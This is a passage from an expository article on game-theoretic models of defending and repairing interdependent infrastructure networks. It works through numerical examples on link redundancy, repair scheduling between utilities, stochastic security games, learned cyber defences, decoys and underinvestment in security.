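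Knowing this, the defender builds the 15-link Harary network. It costs 0.30 and nobody attacks it, so the defender earns 0.70. A tree would earn 0.67, because the attacker would cut one link, the network would be down for 0.13 of the year, and the defender would pay for ten links in all. A ring would earn only 0.65, because the attacker would cut two links instead of one and the spare link wouldn't help. Building nothing until after the attack would earn 0.39.

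If the repair takes 0.04 of the year instead of 0.13, a single removal gains the attacker at most 0.04 and costs it 0.05. Even a tree, which has no spare links, is then safe, and the defender earns 0.82 with its nine links. Faster repair raises the defender's payoff by 0.12, which equals the cost of six links.

The next table goes back to the slower repair and varies the cost of an attack.

| Cost of removing a link | Most removals worth paying for | Links needed to deter an attack | Defender's payoff with those links | Defender's payoff with a tree |
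|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

As attacks get cheaper, the defender first buys more spare links and then stops buying them. When a removal costs 0.03, the defender builds a tree, loses one link, replaces it and earns 0.67, while the attacker gains 0.10. If AI-written scripts like those the NSA warned about keep making attacks cheaper, more networks will end up in the bottom rows. Faster repair still helps there. If the delay fell from 0.13 to 0.05, the attacker could afford only one removal, and a ring would earn the defender 0.80.

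Fast repair deters only an attacker who cares how long the outage lasts. The town of Braham recovered quickly but still made the national news. An attacker who wants headlines, or wants to show they can get in, may not mind a quick repair. For the deterrent to work, the attacker also has to know about the repair crew, which is harder to see from outside than a spare line.

### How fast is fast enough?

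*A Dynamic Game Analysis and Design of Infrastructure Network Protection and Recovery* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2017) presents an earlier version of the game, in which the repair delay is given. In the 2019 paper, the defender can also choose the delay, and shorter delays cost more. Its case study is a team of ten drones that relay communications after a disaster. Creating a link costs 0.05, cutting one costs 0.125, and being ready to repair within a delay *r* costs (1 − r)⁴.

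The best plan is a ring of ten links with a repair delay of 0.25, which earns the defender 0.183. A tree needs only nine links, but it is safe only if the delay is below 0.125. That much readiness costs 0.59, more than the 0.55 the defender has left after paying for the links. Adding a tenth link to form a ring costs 0.05 and means that the attacker must remove two links instead of one. The defender can then take twice as long to repair, which lowers the cost of readiness from 0.59 to 0.32. Repairing any faster would bring no further benefit, because the attacker already stays away.

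The attacker can also choose when to attack. In a case with lower link and removal costs, Chen and colleagues found that it did best to wait until just after the middle of the year, when too little time was left for a repair to be worthwhile. Waiting raised its payoff from 0.32 to 0.435. Late in the year, the attacker may also benefit from doing extra damage. Suppose it attacks the ten-node network 0.8 of the way through the year, with a repair delay of 0.13 and a removal cost of 0.01. Only 0.07 of the year would remain after a repair, so the defender would replace three links but not four. The attacker therefore removes four, and the network stays down.

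These last results come from the model's fixed end date, after which service has no value. A real water company would still repair its network at the end of the year. But the extra damage could plausibly occur in practice, since an owner may abandon an old line or a small plant if rebuilding it costs more than it will ever earn.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is that service is all or nothing, so an attack that cuts off one node in ten counts as taking down the whole network. The model also leaves out how much each link carries, so a spare link counts as a full replacement even if it can't carry the load, as in the earlier example of the city with three power lines.

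In *Competitive percolation strategies for network recovery*, Smith, Pósfai and colleagues (2019) simulated rebuilding the power grid of Shelby County, Tennessee, after the loss of all 76 of its lines. Unmet demand cost far more than the repairs. The repair order with the lowest total cost first created many small islands, each with roughly enough supply for its own customers, and joined them only near the end. A rule that connected as many nodes as possible left large parts of the county without power until the last steps. Engineers in Chile also built five separate islands after the 2010 earthquake and connected them at the end. The three-stage game would count such a grid as down for almost the whole recovery, even after most customers had electricity again.

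The same study suggests that building spare links can also help with repair. On artificial power grids, more redundant lines made recovery faster and cheaper, although the planner had to compare more possible repairs at each step to get the benefit. In the three-stage game, by contrast, the delay doesn't depend on how many links the defender has built.

Real links also differ in cost. A cable under a river, for example, costs more than one under a street. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average cost, or the highest one to be cautious. Similarly, they suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's costs plan for the expected value, but this can go badly wrong. In the ten-node example with the slower repair, if a removal is equally likely to cost 0.03 or 0.07, the defender would plan for 0.05.

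| Network | Payoff if a removal costs 0.03 | Payoff if a removal costs 0.07 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 9 links | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ring, 10 links | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| Harary network, 15 links | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.625 |

The best network for the average cost of 0.05 has 15 links, but it is the worst of the three. It is too weak to stop the attacker with low costs and stronger than necessary against the one with high costs. As with hardening plans, the defender should test each network against several kinds of attacker.

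### Networks with two layers

In *Optimal Secure Multi-Layer IoT Network Design*, Chen, Touati and Zhu (2017) design a two-layer network in which one layer is more important than the other. The whole network must stay connected after an attacker removes a certain number of links, and the nodes in the more important layer must stay connected after a larger number of removals, if necessary through the other layer. The defender can also buy protected links, which cost more but can't be removed.

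Suppose four control centres must stay connected after an attacker cuts any three links, while six field stations need to survive the loss of only one. The centres can't do this on their own, because each has only three others to link to and the attacker could cut all three links. The stations can provide a fourth route. Each centre links to the other three, which takes six links. Three stations then form a chain between one pair of centres, and the other three form a chain between the other pair, which takes eight more. Every centre now has four links and every station has two, and no design with ordinary links could use fewer than 14 in total. Giving all ten nodes the centres' level of protection would take 20.

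The cheapest design depends on the price of protected links. Three of them can permanently connect the centres, and seven ordinary links can then form a loop from the centres through all six stations and back. This is cheaper than the 14 ordinary links if a protected link costs less than 2.3 times as much as an ordinary one. Below about 1.2 times, joining everything with nine protected links is cheaper still.

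A single designer chooses both layers here, but *Interdependent Network Formation Games* (Chen and Zhu, 2016) gives each layer its own designer. The two designers choose their links separately and respond to each other's choices. They reach a Nash equilibrium in a finite number of steps, which Chen and Zhu compare with the design the two would choose as a team. But both designers want the combined network to stay connected, so their interests conflict much less than those of two companies that serve different customers.

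### Money for prevention and money for clean-up

Cyber defenders face a similar choice when an attack takes over machines instead of cutting links. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who splits a fixed budget between preventing break-ins and cleaning up after them. After the attack, an imperfect detector signals which machines the attacker has probably taken over, and the defender divides the clean-up money accordingly. The defender should spend more on prevention as the detector improves.

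A good detector can make it worth spending more on prevention, even though it also makes clean-up more effective. Suppose a defender has a budget of 10 for two equally important pumping stations, and the attacker spends 1 on each. The chance of a break-in at a station is 1/(1 + prevention money spent there), and recovery takes 1 + 5/(clean-up money spent there). Without a detector, the best plan puts 5.2 into prevention. With a perfect detector, it puts in 5.8, and the expected loss is a quarter lower.

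With the detector, if only one station is hit, the defender spends all the clean-up money there. Preventing a break-in at one station therefore also speeds up recovery at the other. Without the detector, the defender has to divide the money evenly and loses this benefit.

Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues also found that detectors bring the largest percentage improvement when attacks have a low chance of success. However, the attacker's spending is fixed throughout, so it does not respond to the defender's choices as a strategic opponent's would.

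### Two utilities whose repair orders clash

So far, one defender has chosen the order of all the repairs. After a real attack, the power and water companies each send their own crews and start with their own customers. *Interdependent Scheduling Games* (Abeliuk, Gaspers and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when each owner chooses its own repair order. In this model, each owner has the same number of repairs and finishes one per day. A repair earns its owner a daily reward, such as customers' fees, starting on the day that it and all the repairs it depends on are complete.

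The numbers in one of their examples could describe a power company and a water company with three repairs each. The power company has to restore a factory worth 10 a day and two rural lines worth 1 a day each. Each rural line feeds a pumping station worth 100 a day to the water company, which also has to mend a small main worth 1 a day.

| Power company's order | Water company's order | Power company earns | Water company earns | Total |
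|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, line A, line B | Main, station A, station B | 33 | 303 | 336 |
| Line A, line B, factory | Station A, station B, main | 15 | 501 | 516 |

The power company needs nothing from the water company, so it reconnects the factory first whatever the water company does. The first row is therefore the equilibrium. The power company gains 18 from this choice and the water company loses 198. Both would be better off with the second order if the water company paid the power company any amount between 18 and 198, provided they could agree on it during an emergency.

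The price of anarchy measures how bad such outcomes can get. Because this game counts rewards instead of costs, the ratio is the highest possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. For *k* owners with *q* repairs each, all worth the same, Abeliuk and colleagues prove that the worst case is at least

k(q + 1)/(q + 2k − 1)

and at most (q + 1)/2. For three owners with ten repairs each, it lies between 2.2 and 5.5.

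The lower figure comes from a case in which every repair by the other two owners depends on one repair by the first. With equal rewards, the first owner earns the same in any order, so it may leave that repair until the tenth day, and the others earn nothing before then. A phone call might be enough to get the repair moved to the first day, since the first owner would lose nothing, whereas the power company in the table would have to make a sacrifice.

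The losses can be larger when rewards differ. Every repair is complete by the last day, so each one earns between one and *q* days' reward under any schedule, and the ratio can't exceed *q*. In a ten-day recovery, the ratio comes close to ten if one very valuable service depends on the repair that its owner values least.

Unequal rewards can also leave the owners with no stable outcome. Abeliuk and colleagues give a case with two owners and four repairs each in which at least one owner wants to change its schedule, whichever pair of schedules they choose. With equal rewards a stable pair always exists, but owners who keep responding to each other's plans may repeat the same sequence of schedules without reaching one.

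Finding the best joint schedule is hard in the worst case, but standard software solved randomly generated problems with up to ten owners and 70 repairs each in about ten minutes or less. *A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (Biswas, Çavdar and Geunes, 2024) describes joint schedules for power and gas networks and for power and communications. Getting separate companies to share their data and follow a joint plan is therefore a bigger obstacle than computing one.

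### Recovery after simulated earthquakes

*Interdependent Network Recovery Games* (Smith, González and colleagues, 2017) allows the owners' networks to depend on each other in a circle, which the scheduling games don't. In its small example, each of two owners has one large customer that it can't supply until the other owner makes a minor repair. Each owner can make one repair in the first period. The table gives the penalties that owners A and B then pay for unmet demand and unused supply.

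| | B repairs the connection to its large customer | B makes the minor repair that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs the connection to its large customer | A pays 14, B pays 14 | A pays 6, B pays 14 |
| A makes the minor repair that B needs | A pays 14, B pays 6 | A pays 14, B pays 14 |

There are two equilibria, and in each, one owner helps the other. The owners prefer different equilibria. If both look after their own large customer, or both do the other a favour, neither benefits in that period.

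Owners may fail to coordinate their repairs even if they share their plans. *Interdependent network restoration*, by Sharkey, Cavdaroglu and colleagues, studied the value of sharing information between owners. In the version that Smith and colleagues analyse, each owner draws up a full repair plan, they exchange plans, and each revises its own. Suppose each owner first assumes that the other will make the minor repair it needs, so both plan to serve their large customers first. Each then sees that the other hasn't planned that repair, and switches to work it can use at once, which is the repair the other needs. Each now sees that its large customer could have service, and switches back. Smith and colleagues proved that under these conditions the exchange never ends.

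They then tested the power and water networks of Shelby County on 1,000 simulated earthquakes at each of several magnitudes from 6 to 9. At magnitude 7, the owners still disagreed after six rounds in only one case, but disagreement became much more common as the damage grew. Alternatively, each owner could make whatever repair looked best at the time, given what it could see of the other's work. This always produces a decision, but as the magnitude increased, its cost relative to a joint plan rose much faster than the cost of exchanging plans. The owner who moved second usually did better, because it could see whether the power was back or the pump was running, but the order made little difference to the total cost.

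Selfishness explains only part of this gap. The joint planner in the simulation could send both repair crews to the same network, while each separate owner could use only its own. At some points the power company's costs alone exceeded the joint plan's costs for both networks, probably because the power company needed the water company's crew. Part of the measured price of anarchy therefore comes from the owners' inability to share crews, and two companies could agree in advance to lend crews without merging their plans.

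Unlike an earthquake, an attacker could target components whose loss would cause a dispute between two owners. The three-stage game suggests how this would affect the defender. With a removal cost of 0.05, the ten-node network needs no spare links if repairs take 0.04 of the year. If a dispute lengthens repairs to 0.13 of the year, the defender has to build six spare links and its payoff falls from 0.82 to 0.70, even though no attack takes place. The delay an attacker can expect depends partly on companies the defender doesn't control.

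In later simulations on the Shelby County networks, owners had little information about one another and didn't always reason perfectly. Cooperating still gave the best results, even when the other owners didn't cooperate. Cooperation mattered most when the others depended on one dominant owner's service, as water and telephone companies usually depend on electricity.

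## How should the defence respond while an attack moves through the layers?

The attacker in the build-attack-repair game strikes once, but a real intruder may take over one machine, wait for days and then use it to reach another. The operator can respond at each step, as Plymouth's staff did when they disconnected their controllers. Game theorists model such contests by tracking which components work and which ones the attacker controls, and letting both sides choose again whenever either changes.

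### A game that keeps a record

The record is called the state. In a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time, and the defender suffers any loss that results at that step. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the two actions. Mutual percolation also tracks which components have failed, but it uses a fixed rule to determine what fails next. The players multiply each future loss by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step until it occurs, so later losses count for less.

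For example, suppose a small operator has a control server that sends commands to a substation and a pumping station. While the server is clean, the attacker can either try to take it over, which harms nobody that day, or strike the pumping station directly, which causes the public a loss of 4. Repairs to the pumping station take one night. The attacker can't reach the substation without first taking over the server. The operator's one crew can watch either the server or the pumping station, and any attack on the one it watches fails.

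Once the attacker has the server, it can shut down either site every day. The public loses 10 each day the substation is down, or 4 each day the pumps are down. The crew can protect one site by running it by hand. Each night the operator has a 20% chance of finding the intruder and shutting it out for good, so the discount factor is 0.8.

The value of a state is the total loss the defender should expect from then on if both sides play as well as they can. It satisfies

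value of a state = equilibrium loss in the game with payoffs (today's loss + 0.8 × value of the next state)

Once the server is lost, each day repeats the earlier game with one guard and two sites worth 10 and 4, in which the defender loses 2.86 on average. The value V therefore satisfies V = 2.86 + 0.8V, which gives V = 14.29. When the server is clean, the value also appears on both sides of its equation, and solving for it gives 9.64. The table shows the one-day game used to calculate this figure.

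| Loss from today onwards | Attacker tries the server | Attacker strikes the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Crew watches the server | 0 + 0.8 × 9.64 = 7.71 | 4 + 0.8 × 9.64 = 11.71 |
| Crew watches the pumps | 0 + 0.8 × 14.29 = 11.43 | 0 + 0.8 × 9.64 = 7.71 |

If the crew watches the server 48% of the time, both columns average 9.64. The server supplies nothing to the public, but it is worth watching almost half the time because of what the attacker could do with it later.

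Computers usually find the values by repetition. They start with every value at zero, solve each state's one-day game, and use the answers as the future values in the next round. After five rounds, the answers are exact for a game that lasts five days.

| Days left in the game | Expected loss, server clean | Expected loss, server lost | Share of time the crew watches the server |
|---|---|---|---|
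| 1 | 0 | 2.86 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 5.14 | 36% |
| 3 | 2.86 | 6.97 | 42% |
| 5 | 5.13 | 9.60 | 46% |
| No limit | 9.64 | 14.29 | 48% |

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a finite zero-sum game of this kind has exactly one set of values, and that each player has a best strategy that depends only on the current state. The repeated calculation always converges, and here each round removes at least a fifth of the remaining error.

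The operator can also use the values to decide when to stop and clean up. Suppose it can disconnect the server for a day and rebuild it, which returns the game to the clean state the next morning. Rebuilding is worthwhile if the loss from the day's disruption is less than 14.29 − 7.71, or about 6.6. That threshold is more than twice the 2.86 that the operator loses on an ordinary day with the intruder inside, so an operator planning only one day ahead would put off the rebuild for too long.

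### Attack graphs and a three-node network

Analysts often start from an attack graph, a chart of the steps an intruder could take. Each point is a stage of the intrusion, such as control of an office computer, and each arrow leads to a possible next stage. A defender can use the graph to look for points that every path to a target must cross. In the example, an intruder must go through the server to reach the substation but not to reach the pumps.

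*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) assumes the attacker has a foothold and moves towards a critical asset while the defender is inactive. The defender first places its detectors, then intervenes at random times without knowing how far the attacker has got. The attacker plans its route as a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with only one player.

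*Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) lets dependence between nodes change as the attack proceeds. Part of each node's value is credited to the nodes it relies on, so losing one node changes the value of the others. Nodes also support one another's security. An attack on an unguarded node succeeds 40% of the time with full support and 70% of the time with none. Guarding the node lowers these figures to 20% and 50%.

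In one example, three nodes have effective worths of 11, 7 and 22, and each side picks one node per step. After a failed attack, the defender has a 30% chance of stopping the intruder for good. If some nodes are already lost, the defender also has a 20% chance of restoring the whole network, which restarts the game.

| Nodes already lost | Attacker's choice | Defender's choice | Expected future loss |
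|---|---|---|---|
| None | Node 1 (61%), node 3 (39%) | Node 3 (93%), node 1 (7%) | 19.6 |
| Node 1 | Node 2 (66%), node 3 (34%) | Node 3 (97%), node 2 (3%) | 18.0 |
| Node 3 | Node 2 (62%), node 1 (38%) | Node 1 (66%), node 2 (34%) | 15.8 |
| All three | Nothing left to take | Nothing left to guard | 7.8 |

Looking ahead on the first move lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 19.8 to 19.6, if the defender follows the equilibrium afterwards. A defender who considered only the current step would always guard node 3, because even when guarded it is a better immediate target than an unguarded node 1.

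The model counts a loss when the attacker takes a node, but none for the time the attacker holds it. The expected future loss of 7.8 in the last row therefore comes entirely from what the attacker could do after the defender restores the network. Restoration raises that loss to 19.6, so a defender who had the choice would leave the network in the attacker's hands. A model of a water or power system would need to count a loss for every hour without service, as the server example does for every day.

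### When there are too many states

A network with *n* components, each either working or lost, has 2ⁿ states, so a network with twenty components has 1,048,576. An earlier paper, *Scalable solutions of Markov games for smart-grid infrastructure protection*, also found that the computation grows exponentially with the size of the system.

If each player can act on just one node per step, as in the three-node game, a modern computer can probably cope with the million or so states of a 20-component system, since it has to solve only a small game at each. With 40 components there would be more than a trillion states. The problem is also much larger if the players can act on any combination of components. A planner who decides separately whether to service each of 20 components has 1,048,576 possible plans in each of 1,048,576 states, or about 1.1 trillion combinations of state and plan. Huang,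 Chen and Zhu (2018), in *Distributed and Optimal Resilient Planning of Large-Scale Interdependent Critical Infrastructures*, consider even 15 nodes intractable without approximation.

A year earlier, Huang, Chen and Zhu, in *A Large-Scale Markov Game Approach to Dynamic Protection of Interdependent Infrastructure Networks*, had proposed a way around this for a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. Most components depend directly on only a few others. Whether a pumping station works tomorrow may depend on its own condition, its power feed and its control server, so there are eight combinations to consider instead of a million. A factored model stores a small table of these combinations for each component and multiplies the tables together.

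The state values also need a shorter representation, because a million of them are too many to list even if the transitions are simple. The usual approximation gives each component a weight and estimates the value of a state as the sum of the weights of its working components. With twenty components, this replaces a million values with twenty weights, which linear programming can find.

Adding up the weights of lost components works badly when components can substitute for each other. Suppose either of a town's two pumps can supply it alone, so losing one does no harm and losing both does 10 units of harm. If each pump has a weight of 5, the planner overestimates the harm from the first loss and underestimates it from the second. Adding an extra weight for the pair fixes this, but a network with many backups needs many such terms.

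Linear programming also requires a "single-controller" game, in which only one player's actions affect the next state, though both can affect the immediate payoff. The server example breaks this condition because whether the attacker gets the server depends on both the crew's location and the attacker's action. The game's value came from a quadratic equation, which no linear programme can reproduce exactly. The single-controller condition is a serious restriction because many real defences slow an attack down as well as limit its damage. In numerical tests, Huang, Chen and Zhu had to trade accuracy against computation, and the resulting defence protected components ahead of unanticipated attacks.

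In *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study plants whose state is a long list of voltages, pressures and temperatures. The defender uses moving target defence, regularly changing the system's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. A neural network estimates the value of each state. The team reasoned that this network could be much smaller because the attacker has few entry points and the defender can change only a few components at a time. On a simulated power system, the smaller network used 94% fewer parameters and reduced the defender's utility by 2.3%.

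The assumption of few entry points fits a patient intruder in one well-guarded plant better than it fits Plymouth, where the attackers had compromised controllers at 16 sites. *A Multi-Resolution Dynamic Game Framework for Cross-Echelon Decision-Making in Cyber Warfare* (2025) instead divides a conflict into small local games, with a larger Markov game that governs which local game the players move to next.

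### Power and subways after Hurricane Sandy

The 2018 study applies the factored approach to repairs, with random failures and no strategic attacker. It models lower Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn, where Hurricane Sandy cut the power and flooded the subway in 2012. Without power, the normal pumps could not drain the tunnels. The subway closure made it harder for crews from Con Edison, the power company, to reach broken equipment.

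The model has ten subway stations and ten microgrids, small local power networks that supply the stations when the main grid fails. Working nodes earn a reward based on passenger numbers. At each step, the planner decides which nodes to service. Servicing always repairs a broken node and keeps a working one from failing at that step.

If costs are additive and servicing a node directly affects only that node, the planner can decide on each node separately. It should repair a broken node if the repair costs less than the node's weight, apart from a small correction for discounting. It should maintain a working node if maintenance costs less than the node's weight times the chance that the node would otherwise fail. A node with a weight of 25 might have a 4% chance of failing while its neighbours work and a 20% chance when one is down. Maintenance that costs 2 is worthwhile only when a neighbour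 is down, because it then prevents an expected loss of 5 instead of 1.

At the World Trade Center, the most important location, the computed plan leaves the microgrid alone only if both it and the neighbouring one at Chamber Street are working. If the Chamber Street microgrid fails, the plan calls for servicing the World Trade Center microgrid even if it is still working.

| Policy | Long-run reward |
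|---|---|
| Computed plan | 985.44 |
| Repair everything broken, leave the rest alone | 979.81 |
| Service nodes at random, mostly broken ones | 947.17 |
| Do nothing | 796.87 |

Deciding node by node took 2.1 seconds and gave the same answer as a search over all joint plans, which took nearly four hours. The gain over simply repairing whatever breaks was only 0.6%. The linear programme also gives an upper limit on the reward of any policy, here 989.30, and the simple repair rule was already within about 1% of it. A clever attacker might make anticipation more valuable by striking the neighbours of important nodes, but this study doesn't show by how much.

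Huang and colleagues also assume there are always enough crews. If two broken nodes need the same crew, the planner can't decide on them separately, and such a shortage is likely just when the damage is worst.

### An attacker who can predict the defender

An operator that doesn't know the transition probabilities could use software that learns a defence from experience. In Q-learning, a common method, the software keeps a score for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the score of the action it took a little towards the result, which includes the best score available in the next state. It then chooses its next action at random, favouring those with high scores.

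*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of defender on nearly the same three-node network as Nguyen and colleagues. The attacker knows the game and the defender's learning rule and sees every move, so it can calculate the defender's scores and the probability of each choice. It treats the defender as part of the environment and plans ahead with a neural network that takes the defender's 36 scores as input.

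The omniscient attacker consistently earned much more than one that used ordinary Q-learning. It also did better than an attacker that knew the scores but looked only one step ahead, and a larger neural network increased its advantage. When the defender made its choices more random, the gap between the omniscient attacker and the Q-learning attacker narrowed, but both earned more because a more random defender guards the wrong node more often.

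As in the patrol game, an equilibrium defender would lose nothing if the attacker knew its odds, but a learner's odds keep changing. In the server example, if the crew's share of time at the server drifts from 48% to 20%, the attacker can attack the server and raise the expected loss from 9.64 to 10.7. If the share drifts to 80%, it can attack the pumps and raise the loss to 10.9. The attacker may also accept a poor result on one day to push the learner's scores the way it wants.

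Arslantas and colleagues didn't test a defender that plays an equilibrium strategy. Their results therefore show how much a defender loses by learning predictably compared with facing a less informed opponent, but not compared with using the best defence. Few real attackers could observe every move and know the exact algorithm. Even so, an operator that buys a learning system should ask how it performs against an attacker who has a copy of it.

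### Decoys in both layers

A defender can also try to mislead the attacker with decoys, such as servers or sensors that do no useful work, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. In the server example, decoys would help mainly by detecting the intruder sooner. If they raised the nightly chance of catching the intruder from 20% to 50%, the expected loss from a clean start would fall by about three-quarters, from 9.64 to 2.36.

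*Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) models a military site where ground robots guard physical assets and depend on computers for control. The site has five known flaws in its cyber layer and three in its physical layer. The defender copies each component into the other layer, for example by pairing a fake sensor with a fake server, so that an attacker who compares the two finds no contradiction. In a one-shot Stackelberg game, the defender commits to the probability that its decoys imitate each flaw, and the attacker then picks a flaw to exploit.

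The probabilities come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades flaws on features such as how complex an attack would be. Sayed and colleagues ran the game with two versions of CVSS.

| How the defender chooses decoys | Defender's loss, CVSS version 2 | Defender's loss, CVSS version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg odds | 52.1 | 48.9 |
| Same odds for every flaw | 60.3 | 87.0 |
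| Greedy choice | 58.0 | 102.0 |

Using both layers did better than using either alone, which is unsurprising because a defender with both sets of decoys can always use just one. The payoffs depend only on whether the attacker picks the flaw the decoys imitate, so they leave out the main reason to coordinate the layers, which is that a mismatch between them might give the decoy away. Physical decoys also cost more, and under version 3 the best odds cover only three flaws, all in the cyber layer.

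### Learned defences in simulators

In most of the games so far, the defender can see which components the attacker controls, whereas real defenders see alerts, many of them false. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator in which neither side sees everything. The defender sees its own machines and how unusual their traffic looks, but not whether an intruder controls them. It can scan, clean, update or disconnect machines, or restore an earlier copy of the whole network, and several of these actions interrupt useful work.

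Their case study imitates an intrusion by Volt Typhoon into a network of office-type servers, 40% of which the attacker controls at the start. Each player begins with a short list of strategies. The computer finds an equilibrium for players limited to these lists, trains a good reply to it for each side by trial and error, adds each reply to that side's list, and repeats. Alderson and colleagues' decomposition builds its list of attacks in a similar way.

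The table gives the defender's losses against the learned attack. In the second version, the attacker also has one exploit that the defender doesn't know about.

| Defence | Loss, known exploits only | Loss with one unknown exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 14.7 | 32.4 |
| None | 38.4 | 108.4 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset everything every 30 | 442.2 | 1,500.1 |

In the first version, the attacker gained least against the fixed schedule, 840 compared with 1,328 against the learned defence. The defender still lost heavily because resets destroy finished work. In the second version, the defender lost 1,486 under the schedule even when the attacker made no moves. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how heavily the simulator penalises interruptions, and an operator that resets one machine at a time might do far better.

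The learned defender scanned less when work was more valuable or defence more expensive, and in extreme cases it stopped defending. It also scanned less in larger networks, where each scan covers a smaller share of the machines, and the attacker controlled more machines as a result. Scanning less may be sensible for an office that bears its own losses. For a water company, the payoffs would have to include customers' losses, or the defender would learn to ignore them.

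Other simulators include more of the physical system. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) trains a separate defender for each of several linked microgrids. Each defender sees only its own microgrid's voltages, battery charge and similar readings, and is penalised for false alarms and for cutting off customers. *CSLE* (2026), a platform for training automated security systems, has a much simpler game with three states: no intrusion, an intrusion in progress, and game over. The attacker sees everything, while the defender sees only measurements that differ somewhat during an intrusion.

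### Can anyone know the transition probabilities?

Some parts of these models can be checked against data. In the microgrid game, a power-flow solver calculates how voltages respond to each action, and engineers can compare the results with measurements. In *CSLE*, the model of what a defender observes was fitted to data recorded with and without an intrusion. How often an attack succeeds is much harder to establish. Nguyen and colleagues gave all three nodes the same set of probabilities, the microgrid game assumes a process for the attacks, and in CyGym's case study every exploit works on any machine with the matching flaw.

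CVSS scores grade how easy a flaw is to exploit and don't count actual break-ins, so they are less objective than they look. For one flaw in document-sharing software, Sayed and colleagues' formulas give an attack a 0.86 chance of success under CVSS version 2 and 0.47 under version 3.

They also calculated which single flaw the defender should fix first. The same two flaws rank highest in versions 2 and 3, and although their order switches, this matters little because their scores are almost equal. The benefit changes much more, since fixing the best one cuts the loss by 11% under version 2 and by 46% under version 3. Fixing a third flaw cuts the loss by 42% under version 3 but raises it by 3% under version 2. Fixing a flaw can raise the loss in a game that isn't zero-sum, because an attacker who loses one option may switch to another that hurts the defender more.

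The server example shows a similar pattern if the operator is wrong about its nightly chance of finding the intruder.

| Nightly chance of finding the intruder | Share of time the crew should watch the server | Most that a day's rebuilding should cost | Expected loss from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 48% | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 5% | 63% | 9.6 | 50.1 |

Suppose the operator plans for 20% and the true figure is 5%. Its crew then watches the server too little, but this raises the expected loss by only about 4%, from 50.1 to 51.9. The operator's loss forecast is much less accurate, at 9.6. A rough guess may therefore be good enough for deciding where to send the crew, but not for deciding how much to spend on better detection.

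The operator's records are likely to make it too optimistic about detecting intruders, because it can count only those it has found. Suppose it has caught ten, after an average of five nights each, which suggests a 20% chance of catching an intruder each night. If two others have been inside undetected for two years, the figure across all 12 is ten discoveries in about 1,500 nights, or 0.7%.

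## Do separate owners spend too little on security?

An intruder that one company fails to detect can also harm the companies connected to it. If a power company and a water company give each other's engineers remote access to their control networks, each company's security also depends on how well the other guards its computers. In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Kunreuther and Heal asked whether owners in this position have enough reason to protect themselves.

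Their main example is baggage that airlines accept from one another and rarely check. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the aircraft through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

### Two owners

Each owner could suffer a loss *L*. An unprotected owner has a probability *p* of suffering it through its own equipment and a probability *q* of passing a loss on to its partner. Protection costs *c* and removes the direct risk, but not the risk from the partner. A second break-in causes no further loss.

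If the partner invests in protection, an owner pays *c* if it does the same and expects to lose pL if it doesn't. It therefore invests if

c < pL

If the partner doesn't invest, an owner that protects itself pays c + qL, and one that doesn't expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. Subtracting qL from both gives the condition

c < p(1 − q)L

The second threshold is lower because, with probability *q*, the partner causes the loss anyway and the owner's money has bought nothing.

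If p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1000, the thresholds are 200 and 180. The table gives one owner's expected cost for these values and c = 190.

| | Partner invests | Partner doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Owner invests | 190 | 290 |
| Owner doesn't invest | 200 | 280 |

Each owner saves 10 by making the same choice as the other, whether that is to invest or not. Both investing and neither investing are therefore Nash equilibria, but the cost to each owner is 190 if both invest and 280 if neither does. The price of anarchy is 280/190, or about 1.5.

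If protection costs less than 180, each owner buys it whatever the other does. At 190, an owner will buy it if it trusts the other to do the same, so a believable promise is enough to get both to invest. Between 200 and 280, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma: neither buys protection, although both would be better off if both did. At 240, for example, each owner would gain 40 by breaking a promise to invest.

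Kunreuther and Heal emphasise the case with two equilibria, which they find for a wide range of costs and risks. With two owners and rare attacks, however, that range is narrow. If *p* is 0.01 instead of 0.2, there are two equilibria only when protection costs between 9 and 10, and the owners face a prisoner's dilemma when it costs between 10 and 109.

### Many owners and tipping

The range widens when one owner's failure can reach many others. In the airline model, a dangerous bag can explode on only one aircraft, so adding airlines changes the thresholds very little. But a computer virus can infect every machine on a network, and a blackout can stop every pump on the circuit. The next table gives the thresholds when each unprotected owner has a 0.1 probability of passing a loss to each of the others, with *p* and *L* unchanged.

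| Number of owners | Each invests whatever the others do if the cost is below | All investing is an equilibrium if the cost is below | All are better off if all invest, provided the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 200 | 280 |
| 5 | 131 | 200 | 475 |
| 10 | 77 | 200 | 690 |
| 50 | 1 | 200 | 995 |

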